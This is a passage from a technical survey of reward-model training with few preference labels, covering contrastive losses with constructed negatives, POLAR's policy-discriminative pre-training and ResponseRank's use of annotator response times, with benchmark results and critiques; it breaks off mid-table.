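The reward models in the last section learned from candidates that another model or an automatic check had ranked. Contrastive training can work without that ranking, because it only trains the model to score a positive example above one or more negatives. A negative can be any response that is probably worse, such as the answer to another question or a copy of a good answer with a mistake added. If a reward model can learn what people prefer from such negatives, it may need very few preference labels.

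### Three uses of "contrastive"

The word refers to three different methods in this literature. One adds an extra loss on the reward model's internal representations. In 2024, reward models often represented chosen and rejected responses almost identically, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, observed. They kept the pairwise loss and added a second term:

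total loss = pairwise loss + β · contrastive loss

SimCSE, the version that worked best, runs the same text through the model twice with different random parts of the network switched off. The added loss term pulls the two representations together and pushes them away from those of other texts. Policies trained with these reward models did slightly better in GPT-4's evaluations, and their training was more stable. Both sides of the comparison used the same preference data, so the results don't show whether the method needs fewer preference labels.

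A second group of methods has no separate reward model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) scores a behaviour by the total log-probability that the policy gives to its actions, and trains the policy to score the preferred behaviour above the rejected one. *STAIF* (2026) trains language models to follow complex instructions in a similar way, and found that several negatives worked better than one. These methods can save the work of fitting a reward model, but they don't show how to train one with fewer labels.

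The rest of this section is about the third use, a loss that compares the reward model's score for each positive with its scores for many negatives.

### From one negative to many

The standard loss of this kind is InfoNCE. For a positive with score r⁺ and k negatives with scores r_1⁻, …, r_k⁻, it is

L = −log [ e^(r⁺/t) / (e^(r⁺/t) + Σ_i e^(r_i⁻/t)) ]

where the temperature t sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r⁺/t) gives the form in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026):

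L = log(1 + Σ_i e^((r_i⁻ − r⁺)/t))

With one negative, the loss becomes −log σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/t). At t = 1, this is the pairwise loss.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) explains that, with more negatives, InfoNCE is the negative log-likelihood of picking the positive from the whole set. The probability of that pick is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce model. By the earlier calculation, even a person's pick of the best of a hundred similar responses is worth less than two independent pairwise comparisons.

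InfoNCE also gives the most gradient weight to the negatives that are hardest to tell from the positive. If the positive scores 1.2, the negatives score 0.4, 0 and −1, and the temperature t is 1, the weights on the negatives are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.06. Three separate pairwise losses would give 0.31, 0.23 and 0.10. The hardest negative gets about four times the weight of the easiest under InfoNCE and about three times under the pairwise losses. Under either loss, a negative that already scores far below the positive contributes very little to the gradient.

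### Eight pairs and 64 comparisons

Negatives are cheapest when they are already in the training batch. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, compare every positive in a batch of B pairs with every negative:

L = (1/B²) Σ_i Σ_j −log σ(β(s_i⁺ − s_j⁻))

Here s is the reward model's score and β corresponds to 1/t. The loss averages ordinary pairwise losses, so it differs slightly from InfoNCE. With B = 8, the model scores 16 responses and the loss includes 64 comparisons. Eight compare a positive with its own negative, and the other 56 compare a positive with the negative from a different example.

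If people had labelled the eight pairs, the batch would still contain only eight preference labels, because nobody judged the other 56 comparisons. Some of those comparisons could easily be wrong. Suppose a mediocre answer beat a terrible one on the first prompt, and a good answer lost to an excellent one on the second. The matrix loss would train the model to score the mediocre answer above the good one.

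In the pairwise baseline, a different constant c(x) can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. The matrix loss includes 56 cross-prompt comparisons, so it allows only a single constant shared by all prompts. This makes scores for different prompts comparable, but it relies on comparisons that no person made.

### Captions with one fact changed

Li and colleagues used this loss to train reward models for responses about images, without any preference labels in the training pairs. The positives are human captions from PixMo, a public dataset. A simple program makes most of the negatives by editing these captions. It might change "a red fence" to "a blue fence", alter a number or a position, shuffle the sentences, or replace the end with part of another image's caption. A small share of the negatives are captions of other images. One processor core can make 22,000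 pairs in ten seconds.

The reward model is a frozen vision-language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with a linear head on top. Qwen3-VL takes the image, prompt and response as input. The method takes the model's internal representation from a layer some way below the top and averages it over the words of the response. The head turns that average into a score. Training adjusts only the head, which has 2,048 weights in the 2-billion-parameter version.

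The advantage of editing a human caption over asking a model to write a bad one is that most edits change only one or a few facts. A model-written negative would also differ from the human caption in style, length and authorship, and the head could learn any of those differences. Other methods get their negatives from a different policy, as in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), or construct them in a model's latent space.

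### Why the negatives determine the reward

The matrix loss trains the model to tell positives from negatives, and Li and colleagues work out what score this produces. If the model could give any score to any response, the cross-prompt comparisons would lead it to

s(x, y) = (1/β) · log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + C

where x is the image and prompt, p is how often response y occurs as a positive, q is how often it occurs as a negative, and C is a constant. The score is the logarithm of a density ratio.

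The proof considers two examples, a and b, each consisting of an image, a prompt and a response. Let P be an example's frequency among the positives and Q its frequency among the negatives. Then a appears as the positive and b as the negative at a rate of P(a)Q(b), and the reverse happens at a rate of P(b)Q(a). Training settles where the predicted probability matches the share of cases in which a is the positive:

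σ(β(s(a) − s(b))) = P(a)Q(b) / (P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a))

Solving for the gap gives

β(s(a) − s(b)) = log(P(a)/Q(a)) − log(P(b)/Q(b))

For example, suppose response a makes up 8% of the positives and 2% of the negatives, while response b makes up 3% and 6%. Their ratios are 4 and 0.5, so with β = 1 the model's score for a is higher than its score for b by log 8, or 2.08. The calculation does not use any measure of quality. A response scores well if it is more typical of the positives than of the negatives, so changing the negatives changes the score.

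Suppose that 90% of captions are correct, whatever their topic, and all the negatives are captions of other images. Correct captions are then equally common among positives and negatives, so correctness cancels out of the ratio. The model learns to match captions to images by topic, and gives the same score to a correct and an incorrect caption about the same horses. Now suppose each negative is a copy of the positive with its correctness switched. The correct version is the positive 90% of the time, so its score ends up higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The method can therefore tolerate some errors in the original captions.

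The density ratio is exact only for the 56 cross-prompt comparisons. In the other eight, the negative is an edit of the positive, and according to Pukdee and colleagues, this kind of dependence makes the Bradley–Terry model doubtful. These eight comparisons shift the optimum somewhat. A linear head also can't represent every ratio. With a fixed penalty on its weights, its direction depends instead on the average difference between the features of positives and negatives. This average, which also depends on the negatives, gives more weight to pairs the head still misorders.

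### What different negatives taught the model

The experiments on the 2B model match the theory. The table shows accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of human-labelled pairs of responses about images. The untrained model ranks responses by the probability it assigns them.

| Positive | Negative | Part trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | None | 56.3% |
| Human caption | Caption of another image | Whole model | 55.9% |
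| Human caption | Mostly edited captions | Whole model | 58.2% |
| Human caption | Mostly edited captions | Head only | 68.2% |
| Human caption | A model's caption of the same image | Head only | 36.0% |

With captions of other images as negatives, the model reached 99% accuracy on its training task but scored slightly below the untrained model on the benchmark. The task was too easy to teach it much about quality, and Li and colleagues found that the model had learned a shortcut based on length and style. The two runs that trained the whole model come from an earlier series, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing.

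The last row is a more extreme case. This head learned to tell human writing from a model's, and on a benchmark where models wrote both responses, it tended to score the worse one higher. When the head picked from 16 captions, its picks also mentioned objects missing from the image more often than random picks did.

Even small changes in the negatives can alter the reward without changing the score on a given benchmark. Li and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that compares pictures with text, to rank the edits by how much they lowered the image–text match, then trained separate heads on the top and bottom quarters. Both heads scored about 60% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but on VL-RewardBench one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations and the other was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning.

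### Constructed pairs against curated pairs

The most direct test of the training data compares 15,000 constructed pairs with 15,000 from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset of responses about images. The figures for Multimodal RewardBench cover five categories and exclude simple visual questions and a safety category where the heads' scores mostly reflect response length.

| Training pairs | Part trained | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
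|---|---|---|---|
| Small factual edits | Head only | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Mixed edits | Head only | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 54.4% | 66.0% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole model | 61.3% | 73.5% |

With the backbone frozen, training on the constructed pairs beats training on RLAIF-V by 3 to 5 points, though the mixed edits lead by only 1.9 on VL-RewardBench. The sets have the same number of pairs, but the constructed sets contain more than 6 million response tokens and the RLAIF-V set 2.6 million, because the captions are longer. On the other hand, about a quarter of VL-RewardBench overlaps with RLAIF-V's training data, which probably helped the models trained on RLAIF-V. Without those items, the head trained on small factual edits leads by 7.5 points.

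Training the whole model on the curated pairs removes most of this advantage. The score on Multimodal RewardBench rises to 61.3%, above either head trained on constructed pairs. On the part of VL-RewardBench that doesn't overlap, the fully trained model scores 72.7%, compared with 74.7% for the head trained on small factual edits. A likely reason is that a linear head can hardly fit the curated pairs. It ordered only 55% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs correctly, but 82% or more of the constructed ones. The constructed pairs are therefore better suited to a small head on frozen features, but this doesn't show that they contain more information about preferences.

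RLAIF-V's labels also come from AI models, so these experiments do not show how many human preference labels the edits could replace.

### The comparison with GPT-4o

The largest head, on the 32B model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two scored nearly the same on the other benchmarks, with 73.3% versus 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench and 59.9% versus 59.7% on MMRB2, which covers both text and image responses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how the head compares with current models.

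Li and colleagues also prompted the same frozen 32B model to judge pairs of responses in writing, and it scored 64.6% on MMRB2, 4.7 points above the trained head. The head takes much less computation to use, since it needs one pass per response and generates no text. Training it also takes about a thousandth of the computation of fine-tuning the whole model, not counting the passes through the frozen model that both require.

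On VL-RewardBench, training the 2B head raised accuracy on hallucinations from 59.8% to 76.2% but lowered it on general questions from 52.5% to 42.5%. This is roughly what the density-ratio result predicts, since most of the edits change a fact about the image. With the same recipe, the 2B head scored 99.8% in the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench and the 8B head scored 18.7%, because one favoured short responses and the other long ones.

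### Benchmark rank and best-of-N

Li and colleagues then tested whether methods with better benchmark scores also picked better answers. A policy generated 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images, and each method picked one answer per question.

| Method of picking | Answers from a 2B policy | Answers from an 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
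| Untrained 2B model | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B head | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B head | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect picks | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The 8B head scored higher than the 2B head on VL-RewardBench and on the five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but the 2B head picked better answers from the 8B policy. Neither head was significantly better than the untrained 2B model at picking those answers. Whether the policy's most common answer was right mattered more than the choice of scorer. The 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer across samples, so majority vote did poorly and any outside scorer helped. With the 2B policy, the differences between the heads, the untrained model and majority vote were within the noise.

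Captions were harder. Each policy's most likely caption mentioned an object missing from the image 37% of the time on average. Using the 8B head to pick the best of 16 captions gave 40%, while perfect picks would have given 8%. The head could nearly always tell a caption from a copy with one edit, but the real captions it had to choose between didn't differ by a single edit.

The team then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own outputs, one right and one wrong according to automatic checks. This reduced the figure for captions to 32%, but the head scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for a head trained on edits. The team used the same check to label the training captions and measure the result, so the experiment shows fewer missing objects rather than more accurate captions in general. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for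 models that score individual steps of reasoning. Its label-free model was worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, yet competitive at selecting answers and training policies.

### Web text as preference data

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had earlier applied the idea to text alone in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 tokens of each chunk as the prompt and the rest as the chosen response. The rejected responses are the continuations of the other chunks in the batch, scored under the same prompt. A batch of 32 therefore gives 992 comparisons, but the model has to score all 1,024 combinations of prompt and continuation. Li and colleagues' loss would need only 64 scores for a batch that size.

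The training text came to 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 chunks. Training on it raised a 3B Llama model's RewardBench 2 score by 7.7 points, to 36.2, with gains of 16.1 points in mathematics and 5.4 in safety. These are the highest gains at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The choice of negatives mattered here too. When Fan and colleagues allowed splits in the middle of a sentence, many chunks in a batch came from the same page, and the model gained 7.7 points. Splitting only between sentences discarded many passages, the remaining chunks came from unrelated pages, and the gain fell to 0.8 points. The gain also grew with batch size, from 1.0 points for batches of 8 to 6.7 for 16 and 7.7 for 32.

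They also added a penalty that keeps scores close to zero, because training on such noisy pairs can produce a few very high scores by accident, and best-of-N is sensitive to these. Without the penalty, the reward model's picks on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, got worse as N grew and were eventually worse than random picks.

Fan and colleagues tested the method by training two Llama policies with GRPO. They used several reward models, including a Qwen2.5-7B model with an untrained scoring head. The figures are accuracies on MATH, a set of competition problems.

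| Reward model | 3B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 26.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained head | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on web text | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9% | 46.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9% | 44.7% |

Training on web text brought the reward model close to Skywork's, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs. But the 3B policy gained 13.1 of its 15.2 points with a reward model that hadn't been trained to score. Training the reward model on web text added only 2.1 points for the 3B policy and 0.9 for the 8B one, so policy accuracy on this task is a poor measure of reward model quality.

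### The labels that remain

Neither method avoids labels entirely. Li and colleagues chose the layer for the head by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which consists of labelled pairs. The best layer was 4 below the top for the 2B model, 6 for the 4B and 12 for the 8B and 32B. In the 4B model, it scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer, a larger gap than constructed pairs usually have over curated ones. A rough calculation suggests that only several hundred labelled pairs would be enough to detect a gap of that size. Because the layer was chosen using Multimodal RewardBench, the scores on VL-RewardBench and MMRB2 are better evidence than the scores on that benchmark. Many of the starting models were also instruction-tuned, and developers usually train such models on preference data of some kind.

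One of Fan and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring label efficiency. They trained three versions of the 3B Llama model on the same mixture of curated preference data. The base model gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the version first trained on web text gained 10.4, and Meta's instruction-tuned version gained 13.1. Training on web text first therefore made the preference data more useful, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model was an even better starting point. The paper doesn't report how much less preference data the web-text version would need to match the base model, so we can't calculate a break-even ratio.

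*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares label-free training with training on specific numbers of human labels, though its method is not contrastive. It uses a language model's own latent knowledge to label the data. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled examples beat one trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% when both were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% when both were built on Claude 4 Sonnet. For Haiku, the label-free model had only a slight advantage over one trained on thousands of human labels. High-quality human labels can do better when the language model lacks the knowledge to judge.

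## Pre-training a reward model to tell policies apart: POLAR

Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR) pre-trains a reward model to recognise when the same policy wrote two responses. The labels come from a record of which model wrote each response, so pre-training doesn't require the last section's assumption that negatives are worse than positives. The reward model then learns what people prefer from a set of human rankings. Dou and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS in 2025.

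The idea comes from the objective for training a policy. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is the starting policy with each response reweighted by e^(r/τ), so one can work back from that best policy, π*, to the reward:

r(x, y) = τ · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + c(x)

This is another density ratio, with the starting policy π_ref in the denominator, so choosing a reward amounts to choosing a target policy. Dou and colleagues therefore score a response by how closely it resembles the target policy's output, using a single sample of that output, the reference response, to represent the policy. The formula motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works, because pre-training compares arbitrary policies with each other.

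### Three continuations of the same text

Each pre-training example starts with the first 1 to 1,024 tokens of an ordinary text. A program picks two policies at random. The first continues the text twice, giving a reference a₁ and a positive a₂, and the second continues it once, giving a negative b.

The pool of 184 policies consists of 53 chat models and 131 base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The base models include 78 checkpoints saved during the training of InternLM3-8B. Base models wrote nearly all of the 3.6 trillion tokens. Some of them fell into repetitive loops, which the team shortened but did not remove, because a tendency to loop also helps to identify a policy.

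The reward model reads the prompt and the reference, then a separator, then the prompt again and the candidate. A linear layer then produces the score, as in other scalar reward models. The loss is the pairwise loss with the reference added to both sides:

L = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" Policy A usually answers in a sentence and is right 70% of the time, while policy B usually answers in one word and is right 60% of the time.

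| Response | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | 63% | 6% |
| "The capital is Sydney." | 27% | 4% |
| "Canberra." | 7% | 54% |
| "Sydney." | 3% | 36% |

Suppose policy A writes "The capital is Canberra" as the reference and "The capital is Sydney" as the positive, while policy B writes "Canberra" as the negative. If the model scores the Sydney sentence −1 and "Canberra" 0, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the score of the Sydney sentence even though it is wrong. Across all examples with this reference and these two candidates, the wrong sentence is the positive 90% of the time.

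The result changes if the policies differ in accuracy instead of format. If both answer in one word, but A is right 90% of the time and B 20%, "Canberra" is the positive in 80% of the examples that compare it with "Sydney" when the reference is "Canberra". When the reference is "Sydney", "Sydney" is the positive in 87% of them. The model therefore learns to match the reference on whatever separates the policies, and doesn't learn which answer is right.

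In the caption experiment, a head learned to prefer human writing to a model's from pairs in which the human text was always the positive. POLAR instead uses every policy's outputs as both positives and negatives, so a style is good only if it matches the reference.

### Human rankings and references

For fine-tuning, company staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response serves as the reference, the second as the chosen response and the third as the rejected one. The loss is the same as before. Most prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which already had two responses per prompt. The team added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3.

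After that, POLAR needs a reference for each prompt before it can score responses to it. For policy training, the same four models wrote references for 1.25 million prompts, without human annotators.

The scores depend heavily on how the reference is written. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the reference is a single sentence stating that "strawberry" contains three r's. The 7B model scores an identical answer at 0.69 and an answer with the wrong count at −9.5. In InternLM's *POLAR* code repository, the reference for the same question also spells out the letters. Against that reference, the short correct sentence scores −6.7, while an answer that shows the counting scores −2.0. In both examples, every answer with the right count outscores every answer with the wrong one, though sometimes by very little.

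POLAR did less well on an example with no single right answer, which asked for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. It gave −7.7 to a near copy of the reference that included invented wizards, and −8.6 to an accurate but humourless summary.

### Where 81.0% and 85.5% come from

Dou and colleagues tested the models on RMB and on their own set of real user queries. The top-ranked response served as the reference, and the reward model had to pick the better of the second and third. POLAR-7B was right on 81.0% of STEM questions, compared with 54.8% for the best baseline, and on 85.5% of creative writing tasks, compared with 57.9%.

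The baselines were two InternLM2 reward models, Skywork's 2024 models and WorldPM, a 72B reward model from Alibaba's Qwen group. The 54.8% matches the score of Skywork's 27B model without a reference. The 57.9% doesn't match that model or InternLM's 20B model, with or without a reference, so it probably belongs to one of the other three baselines. With the reference in the prompt, InternLM's 20B model reached 60.7% on STEM, and both it and Skywork's 27B model reached 60.5% on creative writing. That cuts POLAR's lead to 20 points on STEM and 25 on creative writing. The comparison is still uneven, because the baselines weren't trained to use a reference, and seeing one lowered their average accuracy.

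POLAR also compares better with Skywork's model in these two categories than it does overall. Over all categories, POLAR-7B averaged 76.3% and Skywork's 27B model 72.4% without a reference. Skywork's model was ahead on brainstorming, role playing and instruction following. The STEM and creative writing percentages are consistent with only 84 and 76 questions respectively, which would give each of those percentages a standard error of about four to six points.

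### The reference helps accuracy, and pre-training helps policies

The ablation tests the two ingredients separately. All the reward models below learned from the same human rankings. The policy columns show InternLM3-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks after training, compared with 56.5 before.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy, 1.8B | Policy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |
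| Without pre-training | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without pre-training or reference | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |

At 7B, pre-training made no difference to accuracy, and the reference added 5.7 points. The reference also explains most of the main results, because the 7B model without pre-training scored 77.4% on STEM and 86.8% on creative writing. A team that wants only those accuracies could skip the pre-training and fine-tune an ordinary language model with references.

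In policy training, though, pre-training added about 3 points with the 1.8B reward model and 2.4 with the 7B one, more than the reference did. This may be because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards unusual responses, which a reward model trained on the output of 184 policies may handle better. But most of the gain was on benchmarks where a language model usually acts as judge. With the 7B reward model, pre-training added 6.2 points on general chat tasks and 5.0 on instruction following, but less than 1.5 on each of coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Pre-training may simply have made the reward model better at recognising responses that resemble GPT-4o's or DeepSeek-R1's, which such judges tend to rate highly.

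The advantage over other reward models held for all four policies that the team trained:

| Policy | Before training | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

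POLAR's policies benefited from the strong models' references, while the other reward models worked better without them. Access to good answers doesn't fully explain POLAR's results, because fine-tuning InternLM3-8B directly on the same references left its average at 56.4. A crude comparison with references doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a policy trained with an ordinary learned reward model beat one rewarded for word overlap with references by about 13 points on open-ended tasks, although the two training recipes differed in other ways.

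A later run in InternLM's repository used Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.1 on WildBench, a test of real user requests, but only from 67.5 to 68.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Coding scores rose by 9 points on one benchmark and 2 on another. The run didn't include another reward model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to POLAR.

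### When a difference between policies is a difference in quality

A classifier can often identify which model wrote an answer without judging how good the answer is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell five chatbots apart with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words in each response barely reduced its accuracy, so word choice alone was usually enough to identify the model. Telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 was harder, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing.

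POLAR's premise is most plausible for policies that share a style and differ in ability. Two checkpoints from one training run come close, since they share an architecture and differ mainly in how much they have learned. If POLAR drew base models uniformly, about 35% of the base-model pairs would be two InternLM3-8B checkpoints. When models come from different families, the reward model can easily tell them apart by style instead of ability. The ablations don't vary the pool of policies, so it's unclear which pairs account for the gains.

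Knowing which system produced a response can still help predict preferences. In *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preferences between descriptions of emotion, a rule based on which system usually wins matched 66% of the labels, about as many as trained judges did. *IsoVRBench* (2026) found that knowing which two generators made a pair of videos was enough to predict 74–78% of preference labels. But this shortcut can fail. In the video study, a reward model trained on human preferences overrated the two generators it had seen in training and underrated two it hadn't.

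Fine-tuning corrects some of this. In the Canberra example, an annotator would rank the one-word correct answer above the full-sentence wrong one, and the loss would penalise the model for matching the format. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8B model's accuracy was 66.3%, close to the 65.5% from comparing each response with the reference using OpenAI's embedding model. Fine-tuning on human rankings raised it to 74.0% overall, and from 64.5% to 85.5% on creative writing.

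But fine-tuning can't teach POLAR to recognise an answer that improves on the reference, because the reference is always the top-ranked response of the three. This matters little while the policy is weaker than the models that wrote the references. Once the policy catches up, POLAR may give a better answer less reward because it differs from the reference.

### Scaling and the cost of pre-training

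The team trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the pre-training loss on held-out data:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

where N is the number of parameters and C the training computation. The fits are close, with R² near 0.99, but the exponents are small. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by 9%, and ten times as much computation by 8%. The curves also measure how well the model tells policies apart. They don't show that agreement with people improves at the same rate.

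Both released models started from InternLM2.5 language models. The 1.8B model was pre-trained on 0.94 trillion tokens, which took about 18,000 GPU-hours. The 7B model was pre-trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about 160,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning it took 8 GPU-hours. These totals exclude the computation used to generate the corpus. Models with more than 70 billion parameters generated some of that corpus.

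*GRAM-R²* (2025) instead uses a reward model to label the unlabelled data, then adds these labels to the original training set. This approach needs no large pool of policies, but the model can end up training on its own labelling errors.

### Has POLAR saved human labels?

Dou and colleagues argue that POLAR needs far fewer labels than other reward models. They list 150,000 labelled examples for POLAR, 15.1 million for WorldPM and 40 million for Skywork's 8B model. But the 40 million figure is the size of the pool for Skywork's later V2 models. The 8B model in these experiments was trained on about 80,000 pairs, as the paper's own description of the baselines confirms. WorldPM's pairs came mostly from public forums, so most of them didn't have to be commissioned.

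POLAR used more human labels than Skywork's 2024 models. People ranked all 150,000 of its examples, whereas models judged most of Skywork's pairs. By the earlier calculation, a ranking of three responses is worth about 2.3 independent pairs, so POLAR's set is worth roughly 350,000 pairs.

The ablation is better evidence. It shows that pre-training leads to better policies from the same 150,000 rankings, at least for InternLM3-8B. It doesn't show how many more rankings the model without pre-training would need to produce equally good policies. Measured by accuracy, the 7B model without pre-training was already at least as good. Pre-training might still save labels when there are only a few thousand, too few to teach the model the same things.

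Even then, the saving would have to justify the cost of the computation. If a GPU-hour costs $2, pre-training the 7B model costs about $320,000, enough to buy 460,000 to 3.2 million labels at the prices Skywork's team estimated. The expense makes more sense if many teams reuse the model. InternLM has released the pre-trained model, *POLAR-7B-Base*, so that others can fine-tune it on their own preference data. Anyone could now produce the missing learning curves without repeating the pre-training, by fine-tuning both this model and an ordinary InternLM2.5 model on 1,500, 15,000 and 150,000 rankings and training a policy with each resulting reward model.

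## Using preference strength and synthetic pairs

Learning curves, which POLAR lacks, exist for two methods that start from a fixed set of labelled pairs. ResponseRank adds information about how strong each preference was, and LENS adds synthetic pairs made from the real ones.

### Reading strength from response times

Preference strength can help predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then they probably prefer B to C. HelpSteer's annotators stated the strength of each preference, which takes extra effort. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers strength from other signals, such as response time, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

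Response times are hard to compare across people. Suppose one annotator takes 2 seconds over a clear choice and 4 over a close one, while a slower annotator takes 6 and 12. In a single ranking by speed, the first annotator's close choice would look stronger than the second's clear one. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups where a given time indicates roughly the same preference strength, such as one annotator's answers. It also uses only the order of the times, so if an annotator takes a break during a comparison, that comparison just moves to the bottom of the ranking.

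### Ranking comparisons above a zero

The items in these rankings are whole comparisons, not responses. Each comparison has a score s = r_chosen − r_rejected, the reward model's gap between the two responses. ResponseRank sorts a group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an anchor at the end, an artificial item whose score is always 0. It then applies the Plackett–Luce loss to the whole list:

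L = −Σ_{j=1}^{k} log [ e^(s_j) / (e^(s_j) + e^(s_{j+1}) + … + e^(s_k) + 1) ]

Here k is the number of comparisons in the group, and the 1 is the anchor's strength, e^0.

The anchor ranks below every comparison, so the loss favours positive gaps. Without it, adding the same number to every gap would leave the loss unchanged. Gaps of −0.3, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.5 would then fit a ranking as well as 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, even though the model would score the wrong response higher in every pair.

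If a group contains only one comparison, the loss becomes −log[e^s / (e^s + 1)] = −log σ(s), which is the Bradley–Terry loss. Pairs without a strength signal can therefore still be used for training, each in its own group.

Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the method with four comparisons from one group. The last two columns below add each comparison's weight in the gradient. A training step widens the gap if the weight is positive and narrows it if the weight is negative.

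| Preference | Response time | Gap | Weight, pairwise loss | Weight, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ over b₁ | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| a₂ over b₂ | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| b₃ over a₃ | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| b₄ over a₄ | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| Anchor | none | 0 | none | fixed |

The model gives this ranking a probability of 0.41 × 0.35 × 0.48 × 0.62 = 0.043. The pairwise loss would widen all four gaps, especially the smallest. ResponseRank widens the gaps for the quick decisions and narrows the one for the slowest, because a slow decision suggests that the two responses were close. (The two times of 1.7 seconds are tied. The calculation uses the order shown, but in real training the method puts tied comparisons in separate rankings.)

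Four preference labels contain at most four bits, and the order of the four comparisons could add up to 4.6 more. But if the fourth annotator was slow because the text was long, the loss narrows a reward gap that perhaps should be wide.

### Fifty simulated comparisons

The first experiments used simulated annotators with a known reward function. Each reward model trained on at most 50 comparisons between items with 20 numerical attributes. The comparisons fell into five groups, each with its own random speed. Kaufmann and colleagues generated the choices in three ways: always picking the better item, choosing by the Bradley–Terry model, or choosing by a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. The last two methods picked the worse item about 8% of the time. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, averaged over 100 runs.

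| Simulated choices | Pairwise baseline | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, one big group | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better item | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the baseline's final results with 61% to 83% of the comparisons, or roughly 31 to 41 instead of 50. It saved the least under the drift-diffusion model, where response times were the noisiest. ResponseRank also learned the sizes of the gaps better, raising the correlation between true and predicted sizes from 0.50–0.53 to 0.56–0.68.

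Shuffling the response times shows that the gain came from the signal in them, and that a useless signal makes results worse. With shuffled times, ResponseRank did worse on 50 comparisons than the baseline did on 25. With all the annotators pooled into one group, it scored 4 to 6 points below the baseline, although the paper's text describes that version as slightly better.

A simpler alternative is to predict the response time from the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with the exact formula that had generated the times in the first setting. The method reached 83.2% accuracy when all the annotators were equally fast, slightly above ResponseRank, but only 64.2% when their speeds differed. ResponseRank avoids this drop by ranking within groups.

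### Agreement between annotators

The language experiments used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and said whether their preference was clear or slight. Kaufmann and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tried several signals of preference strength. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
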